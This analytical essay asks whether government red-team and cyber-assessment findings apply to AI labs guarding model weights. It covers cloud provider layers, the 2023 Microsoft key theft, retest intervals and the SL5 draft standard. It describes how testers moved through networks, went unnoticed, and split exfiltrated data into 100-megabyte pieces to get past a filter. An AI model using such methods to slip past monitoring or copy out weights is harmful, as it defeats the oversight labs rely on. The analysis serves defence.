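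At Operator B, the red team collected 61 private keys from users' home folders on the Linux network. Two of the accounts they opened had full control over hundreds of servers. Engineers at a lab also use keys to log in to many machines, and some probably keep them in their home folders too. At Operator A, the testers took over the software that manages employees' computers remotely, gave one of its user accounts administrator rights, and used it to run their own program on the computer of a target system's administrator. A lab that manages its laptops remotely has comparable software, whatever operating system the laptops run.

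Trust between organisations gave the testers further routes. From the federal agency they broke into one partner organisation and through it reached another, cracking weak passwords at both. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely cover such paths because of network ownership, legal agreements and vendors' secrecy. Operator A's internal documents listed a block of cloud addresses that it treated as its own, but they belonged to a public cloud. The red team obtained one from the same provider, and an administrator's computer connected to the cloud addresses without trouble. The testers planned to reach the target system this way, but the test ended first. Labs that depend heavily on rented computing have many chances to mistake a provider's addresses for their own.

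A request for a second login code stopped the testers at one of Operator A's two target systems. At Operator B they could read and alter data from industrial equipment, but they never found a path to the network the equipment was on. The federal agency had put no noticeable extra protection around its most sensitive servers, and the testers reached them. The three tests suggest that someone who controls the office network can quickly reach systems with ordinary protection, but will reach those the organisation has deliberately set apart more slowly or not at all.

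The military evidence also shows that large organisations can fix the weaknesses that let attackers move easily through their networks. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E reported that at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so thoroughly that red teams could not break in or move around even when given access to the network. DOT&E also reported in its fiscal 2021 chapter that red teams have difficulty where well-trained people actively defend a network built on zero trust.

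The finding applies to a lab's ordinary systems, such as email, source code and research notes, unless the lab has done what those commands did. Outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to the weights, because they don't know whether someone who controls the lab's login system, or the system that manages its laptops, can give themselves access to the weights without a second person's approval. Anthropic's admission about sophisticated insiders makes this a reasonable worry there, because an intruder with an administrator's account has much of an insider's power.

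### Noticing the intruder

CISA states that the federal agency's defenders did not detect the red team during the attack phase, although they had collected a good deal of evidence. The agency's security software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing file, but staff did not review its alerts every day. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd network behaviour without the security centre's knowledge. The testers could see this investigation, so they reinstalled their software elsewhere and carried on. The defenders also did not monitor lookups of internet addresses, where attackers commonly hide traffic, because they believed that their parent body did. Logs went back only 60 to 90 days, less than the length of the intrusion.

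It also mattered that the defenders were used to catching the agency's own red teams, which relied on particular tools. When they found one of CISA's programs, they wrote rules to recognise it. The rules detected several similar programs but missed all six of the other toolkits the testers were using.

Operator A, whose security CISA considered mature, noticed nothing in three months, even when the red team tried to provoke a response. Operator B's defenders began to hunt for intruders only after CISA officially notified them of the weakness on the web server. They then did quite well, cutting the red team back to four machines over several weeks and spotting an administrator's stolen key because it was used at unusual hours. But they missed most of the activity on the Windows side, where the red team already controlled the login system.

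These findings matter for the theft of weights because a thief has to move a lot of data out. At the federal agency, a fault in one of the testers' programs sent 8 gigabytes over the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not treat the traffic as unusual. The red team went unnoticed for five months, and at 8 gigabytes every afternoon it could have copied about 1.2 terabytes in that time. A thief would probably try to go faster, and the test does not show at what speed the agency would have noticed.

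Operator B's result is more encouraging. When the red team tried to send out one gigabyte of mock secrets, a filter apparently blocked it. The testers then cut the file into 100-megabyte pieces, which got through. But within hours the operator had blocked the address the testers used to control its machines and removed their access to the compromised machine. Sending a terabyte would take 10,000 such pieces, which would give defenders far more time to react if someone is monitoring the network.

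In all three cases the sensors worked better than the arrangements for reading them. This problem arises when there are more alerts than people have time to examine, or when teams do not tell each other what they have seen. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 evidence is consistent with this, since groups of local defenders with more resources and training tended to be more capable. A well-funded lab can partly solve the problem by spending more, and it may be able to use AI to read alerts that no person would get to. OpenAI has said that some of its layers of defence use AI, but no published test shows how well they work. However, a lab's engineers do unusual things on its network all day, which may make an intruder's strange behaviour harder to notice.

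In the contractors' case, Anthropic, like Operator B, acted quickly once someone outside the company told it where to look. This was one incident and did not involve a network intrusion, so whether a lab would miss an intruder for months is still unknown. Finding out would require measuring how long a lab's own staff take to notice a red team they have not been told about. Until a lab has measured that time, its planners would be prudent to assume at least several weeks.

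### Weaknesses that managers knew about

The most alarming public evidence of unrepaired weaknesses concerns weapons. GAO found that nearly all the major weapons programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses that could let an adversary compromise the mission. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team copied 100 gigabytes of data. A third put a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The testers generally used simple tools, and GAO thought the Pentagon did not know the full scale of the problem because the tests had been limited.

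GAO also explained why some weapons operate with known flaws. Officials in one programme said they were supposed to install a patch within 21 days of its release, but that testing it fully could take months, because a change to one part of a weapon can disrupt others. A bad patch could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile, not just a nuisance as it would be in an email system. Some weapons must also return to particular locations to be patched.

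Almost none of this applies to an AI lab. Its machines are in offices and data centres, where its engineers or the cloud company's can reach them, and a bad patch usually causes an interruption. A lab may face a milder version of the problem during a long training run, which engineers would be reluctant to stop for an update. But given GAO's explanation for delayed patches, its finding does not carry over to labs.

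The same report describes several officials who believed their weapons were safer than other systems because the weapons had no direct connection to the internet. They had overlooked other ways in, such as radio and radar receivers. A lab that follows RAND's advice for the highest security levels and puts its weights on an isolated network could become overconfident for the same reason, and would need someone to look for connections it had forgotten.

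Operator B left a weakness open because management accepted the risk. Its security team had warned that the software on one of its web servers was out of date and insecure. The team then set up a programme for outsiders to report flaws, and one participant used this flaw to get in. That persuaded management to support a firewall in front of the server, but the staff set it only to record attacks, not block them, and did not check whether the repair worked. CISA's red team later found the same flaw, along with a back door that the earlier tester had apparently left behind. CISA judged that the leadership had miscalculated both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do.

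The federal agency was slow to patch the flaw even when it knew that someone had used it. CISA's team promptly told its contacts there about the unpatched server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. By about then, a working attack on the flaw had appeared in a popular public toolkit.

The cause at Operator B was a manager who weighed the certain cost of a repair against a harm that seemed remote. Every company has such managers, and those at a lab have a strong reason to put off repairs, because strong protection slows down the work that the company is racing to finish. Brianna Rosen made this point about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's admission can be read in the same way, since the company knows that its defences fall short and has gone on developing models. It may have good reasons, as nobody knew how to reach the top level of security when RAND looked into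 it. The finding about accepted risks also applies to labs, where the pressure to accept them is probably stronger than it was at Operator B.

### Second tests

In its fiscal 2023 chapter, DOT&E wrote that commands "almost always" show better protection of their networks and missions in later assessments, which it attributed to the recommendations that come with every assessment. This is the most hopeful government finding but also the vaguest, since DOT&E did not say how many commands it had tested twice, how long it waited between tests or how it measured the improvement. DOT&E also runs the programme that the claim supports, although it is often blunt about the programme's failures.

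Other evidence fits the claim. The fiscal 2023 chapter mentions well-defended parts of networks that had been through several cycles of testing and repair, and reports that defenders at several commands stopped the red team short of its goals more often than in earlier years. DOT&E observed in fiscal 2025 that Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which suggests their crews were noticing more, and measured better use of sensor data at Strategic Command. After the SILENTSHIELD test, the federal agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary, changed over 85% of its service account passwords and rebuilt whole groups of servers from scratch. CISA counted these changes as strengths but has not published results from a second attack on the agency that would show whether they help.

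Part of the improvement might have come without any repairs. If the test office tends to return to the commands that did worst, some of them will do better the next time by luck. Defenders may also learn the testers' habits. The federal agency's staff could catch the internal red teams they knew, but missed nearly everything when unfamiliar testers used different tools. Improvement against a familiar tester may therefore help less against a foreign intelligence service.

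In fiscal 2022, DOT&E found that network defences had improved against low- and mid-level threats over ten years of exercises, but warned in the same chapter that they were falling behind the growing capabilities of potential adversaries. This suggests that a command can do better on every retest and still be further from stopping the most capable states.

For the finding to hold at a lab, testers must report specific weaknesses, someone must have the authority and time to repair them, and testers must return to test again. A private company can meet these conditions, and a lab's engineers could probably make many repairs faster than a military command. Whether labs arrange such repeat tests is not public. The finding carries over to those that do, and a lab that wants to learn more than whether it can now defend against the same red team should use a different one for the second test.

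## Commercial cloud: systems the tester may not reach

The federal agency that CISA tested could rebuild whole groups of servers afterwards because it ran them, but an AI lab that rents its machines can rebuild only its own software. The cloud provider owns the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides the hardware among customers, and a red team hired by the lab normally has no permission to attack them. Results from networks that the defender owned outright are therefore a poor guide to a large part of a lab's defences.

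### Who looks after which layer

GAO (2026) defines cloud computing as on-demand access to shared pools of computing resources, such as servers and storage, that customers can obtain and release quickly. On most clouds, a program called a hypervisor splits each physical server into virtual machines and keeps different customers' machines separate. A customer's administrators start machines, set up storage and grant permissions through the control plane, the central management system that the provider's engineers build and run.

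The industry calls the resulting split of duties "shared responsibility". The dividing line moves with the type of service. A customer who rents bare machines looks after everything from the operating system upwards. One who rents a platform looks after its own programs and data, and one who rents finished software, such as email, looks after little more than user accounts and settings. The usual arrangement for a lab that rents machines looks like this:

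| Layer | Who runs it | What the lab's red team can normally attack |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts, permissions and keys | Lab | All of it |
| Training code, storage settings, operating systems | Lab | All of it |
| Control plane and the provider's login service | Provider | Only what a customer can do with it, such as exploiting a permission the lab set too generously |
| Hypervisor and the network between machines | Provider | At most, an attempt to break out of the lab's own machines, within the provider's rules |
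| Buildings, hardware and the provider's staff | Provider | Nothing, unless the provider agrees |

The large providers publish rules for such tests, which generally let a customer attack its own accounts but not the provider's systems or other customers. Microsoft's rules let a customer try to break out of certain shared services, but the customer must stop and report as soon as it succeeds, whereas a real attacker would continue.

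There are good reasons for these restrictions. A lab can authorize attacks only on its own systems, not on Amazon's. A tester who took over a hypervisor might see the data of other companies that never agreed to a test, and a mistake in the control plane could cut off thousands of customers.

Sometimes the lab controls even less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their own platforms. On Amazon's platform, Bedrock, Amazon keeps copies of the models, including their weights, in accounts that it runs itself.

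### How much computing the labs rent

OpenAI long relied on Microsoft's Azure cloud and has since spread its work across many providers. In October 2025 it committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, and the next month it agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. Its contracts with CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, came to about $22.4 billion. The Wall Street Journal put its deal with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years. OpenAI also uses Google's cloud, although Google is one of its main competitors.

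Anthropic trains mainly on Amazon's machines and also uses Google's. In October 2025 it announced that it would have access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, and a month later it committed to spending $30 billion on Azure. It also announced plans to build $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. Those sites will serve only Anthropic, but a partner will help to run them.

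Google trains its models in its own data centres, on chips it designs. xAI built a large site in Memphis. Meta builds most of what it uses but also rents some. The amounts have probably grown since these announcements, but the pattern is unlikely to have reversed, because new data centres take years to build.

Frontier AI developers advertise the money, chips and electricity, but they don't disclose which sites hold the weights of their best models or whether their contracts allow them to test the cloud provider.

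### The Pentagon's attempt to test its providers

The military was planning to move its office software, including classified material, to commercial clouds. In its report for fiscal 2020, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that it would be critical to test "the commercial cloud and its hosting infrastructure". It also wrote, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that such tests would require agreements with the providers.

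In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion under which the four compete for military cloud work. That month Congress also passed section 1553 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, which covers the testing of commercial clouds. In Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023), Alex Rossino, a federal market analyst at the software company Deltek, predicted a heavy workload for the Pentagon, which would have to look back at dozens of existing cloud contracts, "if not hundreds".

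In the law, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to establish a policy and plan for testing the clouds that hold the department's classified data. New contracts for such clouds must let the department conduct "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the provider's infrastructure, including the control plane, the hypervisor and other layers that a customer's testers usually can't reach, as well as the supporting systems the provider uses to run the service. The plan also had to explain how the department would amend existing contracts to allow the same tests.

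Congress requires testers in a threat-realistic assessment to imitate advanced state adversaries "such as Russia and China". Some of the testing is cooperative, but in unannounced tests defence personnel try to "penetrate and gain control of the cloud-provider facilities, networks, systems, and defenses" that support the military's work. The Pentagon's chief information officer and the director of the test office can jointly waive the requirements. The law covers only classified data, so it creates no right to test the commercial clouds where a lab rents machines. Those clouds are privately owned, which raises the question of who could compel such a test.

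A year after Congress acted, DOT&E wrote in its chapter for fiscal 2023 that limited access to proprietary cloud infrastructure had prevented the department from independently assessing commercial clouds and the missions that depend on them. It noted that both the Joint Warfighting contracts and the new law required such assessments. Meanwhile, the department was speeding up its move of classified data to these clouds, which the office called a prime target for advanced attackers.

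DOT&E did have some access, as its programme finished two assessments of one provider's zero-trust environment in the same year. The provider offers that environment to customers as a product, so testing it probably doesn't test the infrastructure underneath. DOT&E recommended red-team attacks on the proprietary infrastructure itself.

In February 2024 the Pentagon's chief information officer issued new rules in *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2024), a temporary memorandum due to expire after a year. Every cloud contract had to provide for independent, threat-representative testing by a certified military red team. Contractors could scan for weaknesses or run a penetration test (a narrower, agreed attempt to break into a specific system), but only the military's own red teams could run red-team operations, even where the data was least sensitive. The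 part of the department that owned the data stayed responsible for the provider's performance and had to understand the risks it would inherit. It also had to describe the boundary of its own installation in the contract. A red team could apparently meet the testing requirement by staying within that boundary, without touching anything the provider ran.

Two reports on cloud assessments followed in 2024, according to DOT&E's list for that year. The April report covers the zero-trust environment of Flank Speed, the Navy's office-software service built on Microsoft 365, and the June report covers Oracle's cloud infrastructure. The public list gives only titles and dates, so the tests may have taken place some time earlier. The titles suggest that the Oracle assessment may have gone deeper into the provider's own systems than the Flank Speed one, but they are weak evidence.

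The clearest step forward came between April and June 2024, when testers from the military's Joint Interoperability Test Command attacked the cloud infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, the version of the Pentagon's commercial office software that handles secret data. DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, a chapter of the fiscal 2024 report, describes this as the first operational cyber assessment of a secure commercial cloud under section 1553. The test came at least 15 months after the law passed, and the results went into a classified report. The office running the software had earlier decided not to do a planned assessment before putting it into service.

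DOT&E did not consider that one test sufficient. In the same chapter it recommended comprehensive testing of secure clouds, and its *2024 Annual Report* still listed testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. A table in DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary* marks the section 1553 plan "Complete", but a plan can be complete even if very little testing has been done.

The introduction to the fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, does not mention commercial clouds, though an introduction can't cover every problem. In it, DOT&E promises to cut duplicated effort and make more use of contractors' own tests and existing certification processes. That may save money, but if the office applied the approach to clouds, it would rely more on evidence from the providers, whose systems it had wanted to test itself.

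The provider's staff are even harder to examine than its software. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft said it would stop. A memorandum from the Department of Defense (2025) that month ordered a review of personnel security and insider-threat programmes at defence contractors and cloud providers, "to the maximum extent possible". By then the Pentagon had been buying cloud services for years and had its own certified red teams. A lab without a press investigation or a government behind it would probably learn less about who maintains the machines it rents.

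### The stolen key at Microsoft

A 2023 break-in shows how a weakness at a cloud provider can harm customers who made no mistake. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government, published its account of the break-in in 2024.

When someone logs in to a cloud service, they receive a token, a small file that identifies them. The login service signs the token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone with the key can write their own tokens and needs no password. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained such a key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft should have retired it long before, but it had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a large outage, and had not yet built an automatic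 process. Because of a separate software flaw, the email service also accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for business and government mailboxes.

From May 2023 the hackers used forged tokens to read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The forged tokens let them in without the customers' passwords or second login codes.

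The State Department discovered the theft in June, although Microsoft ran the service. The department's staff had written a rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes, and its licence included the necessary logs, which cheaper licences did not. Microsoft later gave the logs to more customers at no extra charge.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

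If the State Department had hired an excellent red team that spring, the testers could have tried to trick employees, guess passwords and find badly configured mailboxes, and they might have reported that nothing worked. They would have had no way to discover an old key that Microsoft held. But an administrator could have issued them a real token to test whether the defenders would notice a stranger using one, which would have exercised the rule that caught the hackers.

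Forged tokens would threaten a lab's weights if the provider's login service decides who may read them and anyone it approves gets them in usable form. A lab can make it harder to get usable weights by keeping the encryption keys in hardware that the provider's staff can't open, though this does not protect the weights on a running machine. Stealing terabytes is also harder to hide than stealing email. The lesson about forged logins therefore still applies to labs, in that a provider's mistake could let an intruder reach the weights, but a lab that had the logs would have more chances to detect the weights being copied out.

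### Which findings apply to rented systems

Good results from government networks lose the most value when applied to a rented network. DOT&E reported that at least two commands had hardened their headquarters networks so well that red teams given access could not move around. Those commands could let testers attack nearly everything the networks depended on. A lab that gets the same result on a rented network has learned only about its own layers, because its red team would not have tested whether an intruder might come through the cloud provider's layers underneath.

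The same limit applies to DOT&E's finding that commands almost always do better in later assessments, because that improvement depends on the owner making repairs. A lab can repair its own settings, but it can only report a flaw in the hypervisor and wait for the provider to act. When the provider acts, it can fix the flaw for every customer at once, which no military command can do for other commands. The finding applies to the layers the lab runs, but whether it applies to the rest depends on whether anyone is testing the provider.

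Findings about logins and permissions apply well to commercial clouds. On the Windows networks that CISA attacked, control of the central login system gave access to nearly everything. The equivalent in a cloud account is the administrator role, which can start machines, read storage and grant permissions to others. The access keys that engineers leave in scripts or on laptops would be the counterpart of the 61 private keys that testers found in home folders at Operator B. Google's finding about weak or missing credentials among its cloud customers supports this comparison. The provider enforces whatever permissions the customer sets, even unsafe ones, so a lab's red team can test all of this without asking anyone else.

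Findings about configuration errors apply to the cloud for a similar reason. At the federal agency, a former employee had left passwords in a folder that others could open. On a cloud, one wrong setting can expose a storage area to everyone on the internet, and a company that creates new storage every day has more chances to make that mistake.

Red teams can test part of the access between tenants, the separate customers of one cloud. Some of it comes from trust that customers choose to grant, like the trust between the federal agency and its partner. A lab that lets contractors or a data supplier into its cloud accounts has created such links and can ask its red team to follow them.

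The rest depends on how well the provider separates its customers from one another. In 2021 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, used their own Azure account to find a way to obtain the keys to databases belonging to thousands of other customers. Microsoft disabled the faulty feature within days and said it had found no sign that anyone else had exploited it. The researchers had only a customer's access, so a red team hired by a lab could look for similar flaws from the lab's own account. But Wiz found the flaw by closely examining one product out of hundreds, and finding nothing in a few weeks of such work would show little about the other products.

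DOT&E's warning about untested providers may apply to labs more directly than any of these findings, although it describes a lack of testing rather than a test result. The warning depends on who owns the systems, not on the state of one network in one year, as a finding about passwords does. A customer can't test the provider's layers without the provider's agreement, which the provider has reasons to withhold, yet the customer's most valuable data depends on those layers. This applies to Anthropic on Amazon's cloud as much as to the Pentagon on Microsoft's.

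It is unclear how much testing the labs' contracts allow. OpenAI and Anthropic may have negotiated rights to test, or may have seen the results of tests the providers ran. Unless the two labs show that an independent tester has attacked the provider's layers, outsiders should assume that the warning applies to them. It does not apply in this form to Google's own models in Google's own data centres, because Google can order an attack on every layer.

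A lab might find it easier than the Pentagon did to get permission to test a cloud provider's systems. The four companies on the Joint Warfighting contract were competing for a shared maximum of $9 billion, and OpenAI's agreement with Amazon alone is worth more than four times that. Some labs also rent whole sites, where a test that went wrong would endanger few other customers, so the provider would have less reason to refuse. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own stakes in labs that rent from them, and a lab may hesitate to press an investor for permission to break into its systems.

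Congress has begun to extend AI security requirements to the companies that host models. A December 2025 law tells the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys. The framework covers model weights and any contractor that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system, and its strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. Unlike section 1553, which covers classified clouds, the law does not spell out a right to send red teams against the host. It would also be hard to extend to a model that a lab keeps for itself.

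### Do the big providers defend better anyway?

Cloud companies have a strong reply to all this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ far more security specialists than any lab, design some of their own hardware, and can use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others. RAND assumes the use of a cloud provider's data centre even at SL1, its lowest security level. A young company that ran its own servers to avoid depending on Amazon would very likely be easier to steal from.

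The reply is probably right as a comparison, and it is a good reason for most labs to rent, but a lab still needs to know how safe its weights would be with a provider. If a lab's own data centre had a 10% chance of losing the weights to a state in a given year, renting would be better whether the provider's chance was 2% or 8%, but the lab would need to know which. An attacker also gains more from breaking into a provider than into one customer, so a leading intelligence service may put far more effort into attacking the provider. Microsoft had all the advantages of size in 2023, but attackers were still able to use its old key.

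The argument weakens further when a lab uses several providers, because a thief needs only one copy. If the yearly chance of a theft through provider i is pᵢ and the providers fail independently, the chance of losing the weights through at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If weights are held at five providers, each with an invented 2% chance, the combined chance is about 10%. If four of the providers have a 1% chance and the fifth, a newer company, has a 10% chance, the total rises to about 14%, mostly because of the newer company. The size of the big providers is then little reassurance. OpenAI buys cloud computing from at least five companies of very different ages and sizes, though it may well keep its best weights at only some of them.

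Cloud providers do run their own red teams and pay outside auditors, whose reports customers can read. Auditors mostly check that controls exist and that staff follow them, which may not show how well the controls would withstand a patient intruder. The red teams' results would be better evidence, but providers rarely share them. The review board found that other large cloud companies had safeguards for their signing keys that Microsoft lacked, so a lab can't assume that one provider's standards match another's.

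A lab that wants better evidence could ask its provider for a clause modelled on section 1553, naming the control plane, the hypervisor and the provider's support systems. It could also ask for a deadline for the first test, because the Pentagon had the contractual right to test in 2023 and still could not get access.

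## Fast change: how long a test result stays true

A lab that persuades its cloud provider to allow a test will get a report on the provider's systems as they were during the attack. Both companies will then keep changing those systems. Test results go out of date sooner when a network changes quickly, so a reader who restates a finding with its conditions should include the test date and ask what the owner has replaced since.

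### How quickly the tested systems change

Weapons change slowly. The Air Force began the operational test of its KC-46A tanker aircraft in May 2019. By the end of fiscal 2025, DOT&E reports, it had collected 85% of the planned flight data but could not finish until it upgraded the refuelling operators' camera system and a part of the refuelling boom. The F-35 programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E. A tester who finds a weakness in such an aircraft can expect the weakness to still be there a year later. Parts of office networks can also go unchanged for years, like the eight-year-old passwords at the federal agency.

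The labs' announcements suggest a much faster pace. In October and November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced large agreements with two cloud providers. Each provider has its own login service, permissions and storage, which the lab's engineers must connect to their existing systems. The models change too. Anthropic's contractors were misusing Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and by August the company was reporting on an internal model that it rated above the newer Mythos 5. A new model means new weights to store and new decisions about who may use them. This evidence is indirect, because a lab can sign a contract without moving anything for months, and the announcements do not cover how often labs replace clusters, internal tools or permissions.

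Some military software also changes constantly. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, is assembling a group of connected programs for planning, rehearsing and carrying out those operations. Their developers use Agile methods, releasing small changes often, and each program has its own schedule. *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, found that the services' test agencies were "unable to react to the constantly evolving demands" of such programs, so the services kept fielding new capabilities without enough testing. One program, a training platform, did have regular operational tests, so keeping up is possible. DOT&E asked Cyber Command to set a regular schedule of tests, as it had in its two previous annual reports.

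DOT&E found a similar problem among all the programmes it evaluated in fiscal 2025. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included differences between the tested system and the fielded one, although it did not count how many cases had this fault. It recommended testing the hardware and software that troops will use, and collecting cyber data after a system enters service to see whether its defences change. It also described "purple team" events, in which attackers and defenders work together and system owners repair weaknesses almost as soon as the attackers find them.

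The finding that testers fall behind frequent releases also applies to labs, because it results from tests taking longer than the time between releases. Cyber Command depends on separate test agencies, but a lab's own security staff can test a change on the day an engineer makes it, if managers give them the time and authority.

### How often to test again

An access path is any route by which a person or program can reach a protected system, such as an account with permission to read a storage area or a network link from one cluster to another. The figures in the following example are all invented. Suppose testers examine 100 access paths at a lab, and the lab replaces 10% of its paths each month, picked at random. If r is the share replaced each month, the share of tested paths still in use after t months is

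s = (1 − r)ᵗ.

If 10% of the tested paths disappear each month (r = 0.1), 53% remain after six months and 28% after twelve. A six-month red-team campaign would end with nearly half of its original paths gone.

To keep the share from ever falling below a chosen level s, the lab solves the same equation for time. It should retest after

T = ln s / ln(1 − r) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. To keep at least 80% of the paths current when 10% change each month, it needs a test every ln 0.8 / ln 0.9 = 2.1 months.

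| Paths replaced each month | Still in use after 6 months | Still in use after 12 months | Retest interval to keep 80% current | Retest interval to keep 50% current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% | 11.0 months | 34.3 months |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 2.1 months | 6.6 months |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 1.0 month | 3.1 months |

These intervals keep the share of paths unchanged since the last test from falling below a set minimum. If 10% of a lab's paths change each month, the lab could wait about 4.4 months between tests and still average 80%, but the share would fall to 63% just before each test.

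In practice a lab does not replace its paths at random. Suppose half of them change at 19% a month and the other half at 1%. The average in the first month is still 10%, but 48% of the tested paths remain after a year, compared with 28% if every path changed at 10% a month. The lab would save effort by testing the two halves on different schedules. To keep 80% of each half current, it would test the fast half about every month and the slow half about every 22 months.

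The formula only counts replaced paths, but an unchanged path can also become unsafe. When a public toolkit gains a working attack, as happened with the federal agency's Oracle flaw, less skilled attackers can use that attack too. If attackers learn to defeat 3% of the unchanged paths each month, the share of results that still hold after six months is 44% instead of 53%.

A test in which the red team fails to get in goes out of date faster than these percentages suggest, because an attacker needs only one insecure path. Suppose all 100 paths were secure on the day of the test and each replacement has a 2% chance of being insecure, independently of the others. After one month there are 10 untested paths, and the chance that at least one is insecure is 18%. After six months there are 47 and the chance is 61%, so the lab's clean result would probably no longer be true.

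Findings about how an organisation works should stay true longer than findings about its systems. If Operator A's defenders missed the red team because nobody had the job of reading certain alerts, replacing every server would not solve the problem. A lab can treat a tester's list of open attack paths as out of date within months, but it should assume that a weakness in staffing or responsibility remains until someone fixes it.

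Old components can remain in systems that change fast. Microsoft updates its services constantly, yet the signing key that hackers used against its customers in 2023 dated from 2016. Engineers busy adding new systems may have little time to find and switch off the ones they no longer use. A lab that retests only what it has recently changed would miss a key like Microsoft's.

### Buildings, chips and vetted staff

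Software, permissions and staff assignments can change in a day. Secure buildings and new chips take years to design and build, and a lab can't quickly find people who are qualified to guard weights and have passed a thorough background check. Findings about buildings, chips and vetted staff therefore stay true for longer, and the lab has to start fixing any problems much earlier.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the parts that take longest to prepare. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose participants include security engineers from labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants American labs to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. Its parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the aim in *The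 Security Level 5 Taskforce* as being able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A lab could not construct a building or design a chip in that time, so both would have to be ready in advance.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal systems. A control is a requirement, often with blanks that each organisation fills in, such as who must approve an action or how often a test must happen. An overlay keeps the original wording, fills some of the blanks and adds guidance. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers 43 controls in ten families. Thiergart and colleagues intend to add many more, starting from the Pentagon's requirements for clouds that hold secret data.

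The building requirements are based on the rules for rooms in which American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with shielding to stop anyone outside from picking up the equipment's electromagnetic emissions. Every entrance has two interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. A lab would struggle to add all this to an office it already rents.

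The machines that hold the most sensitive weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Only software that the lab has tested and signed may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them, so the chip itself must decide what memory that computer may read. Manufacturers have to design this in before production starts. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for memory isolation, and commercial chip security does not aim to stop physical attacks.

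The draft defines five levels of sensitivity for staff. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The lab interviews candidates for the top two levels and checks their references. But the authors doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against the strongest states, and they leave open whether labs will need the government's help.

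A lab that borrows federal controls still has to decide how often to check the things that change fast. Thiergart and colleagues set intervals for staff, with a review of each position every year and new background checks every 13 to 18 months depending on the level. They let each organisation decide how often to test whether someone could take data out and how often to review the list of permitted software. If a lab also reviewed its access permissions once a year, and replaced 10% of them each month (an invented rate), it would have replaced 72% of them by the next review.

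Federal controls on buildings are easier to apply to AI developers, because a wall or a radio shield works the same way for a company as for an agency. But the approver is different. The draft lets a lab's own chief security officer approve the facility, and it lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance.

A lab that claims to follow NIST controls should also state the level. NIST (2026) assumes moderate-impact systems in its draft outline for organisations that use AI to make predictions. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends protecting the weights of unreleased models with NIST's general cybersecurity framework, an approximate equivalent, or the catalogue's high-impact baseline. The SL5 draft is stricter than both. All three documents use NIST's work, but a lab could follow NIST's draft outline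 and have very little protection against a foreign intelligence service.

The SL5 design would also keep test results valid for longer where it matters most. Engineers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because each program would need testing and signing first. That would slow change inside the enclave while researchers kept experimenting quickly in the rest of the network. In the example's terms, the lab would lower r around the weights and accept a high r elsewhere. Work that needs direct access to the weights would also be slower, which is a real disadvantage for a company in a race.

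### AI agents with their own access

The government tests described so far concern networks used by people and conventional programs. Labs now also use AI agents, models that run commands, write code and operate other software with little supervision. An agent needs credentials to do this and can reach whatever they open. Thiergart and colleagues treat a lab close to fully automating AI research as a primary use for their standard. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own next generation. If agents write and connect more of a lab's software, the share of access paths that changes each month will probably rise, and the lab will have to test more often.

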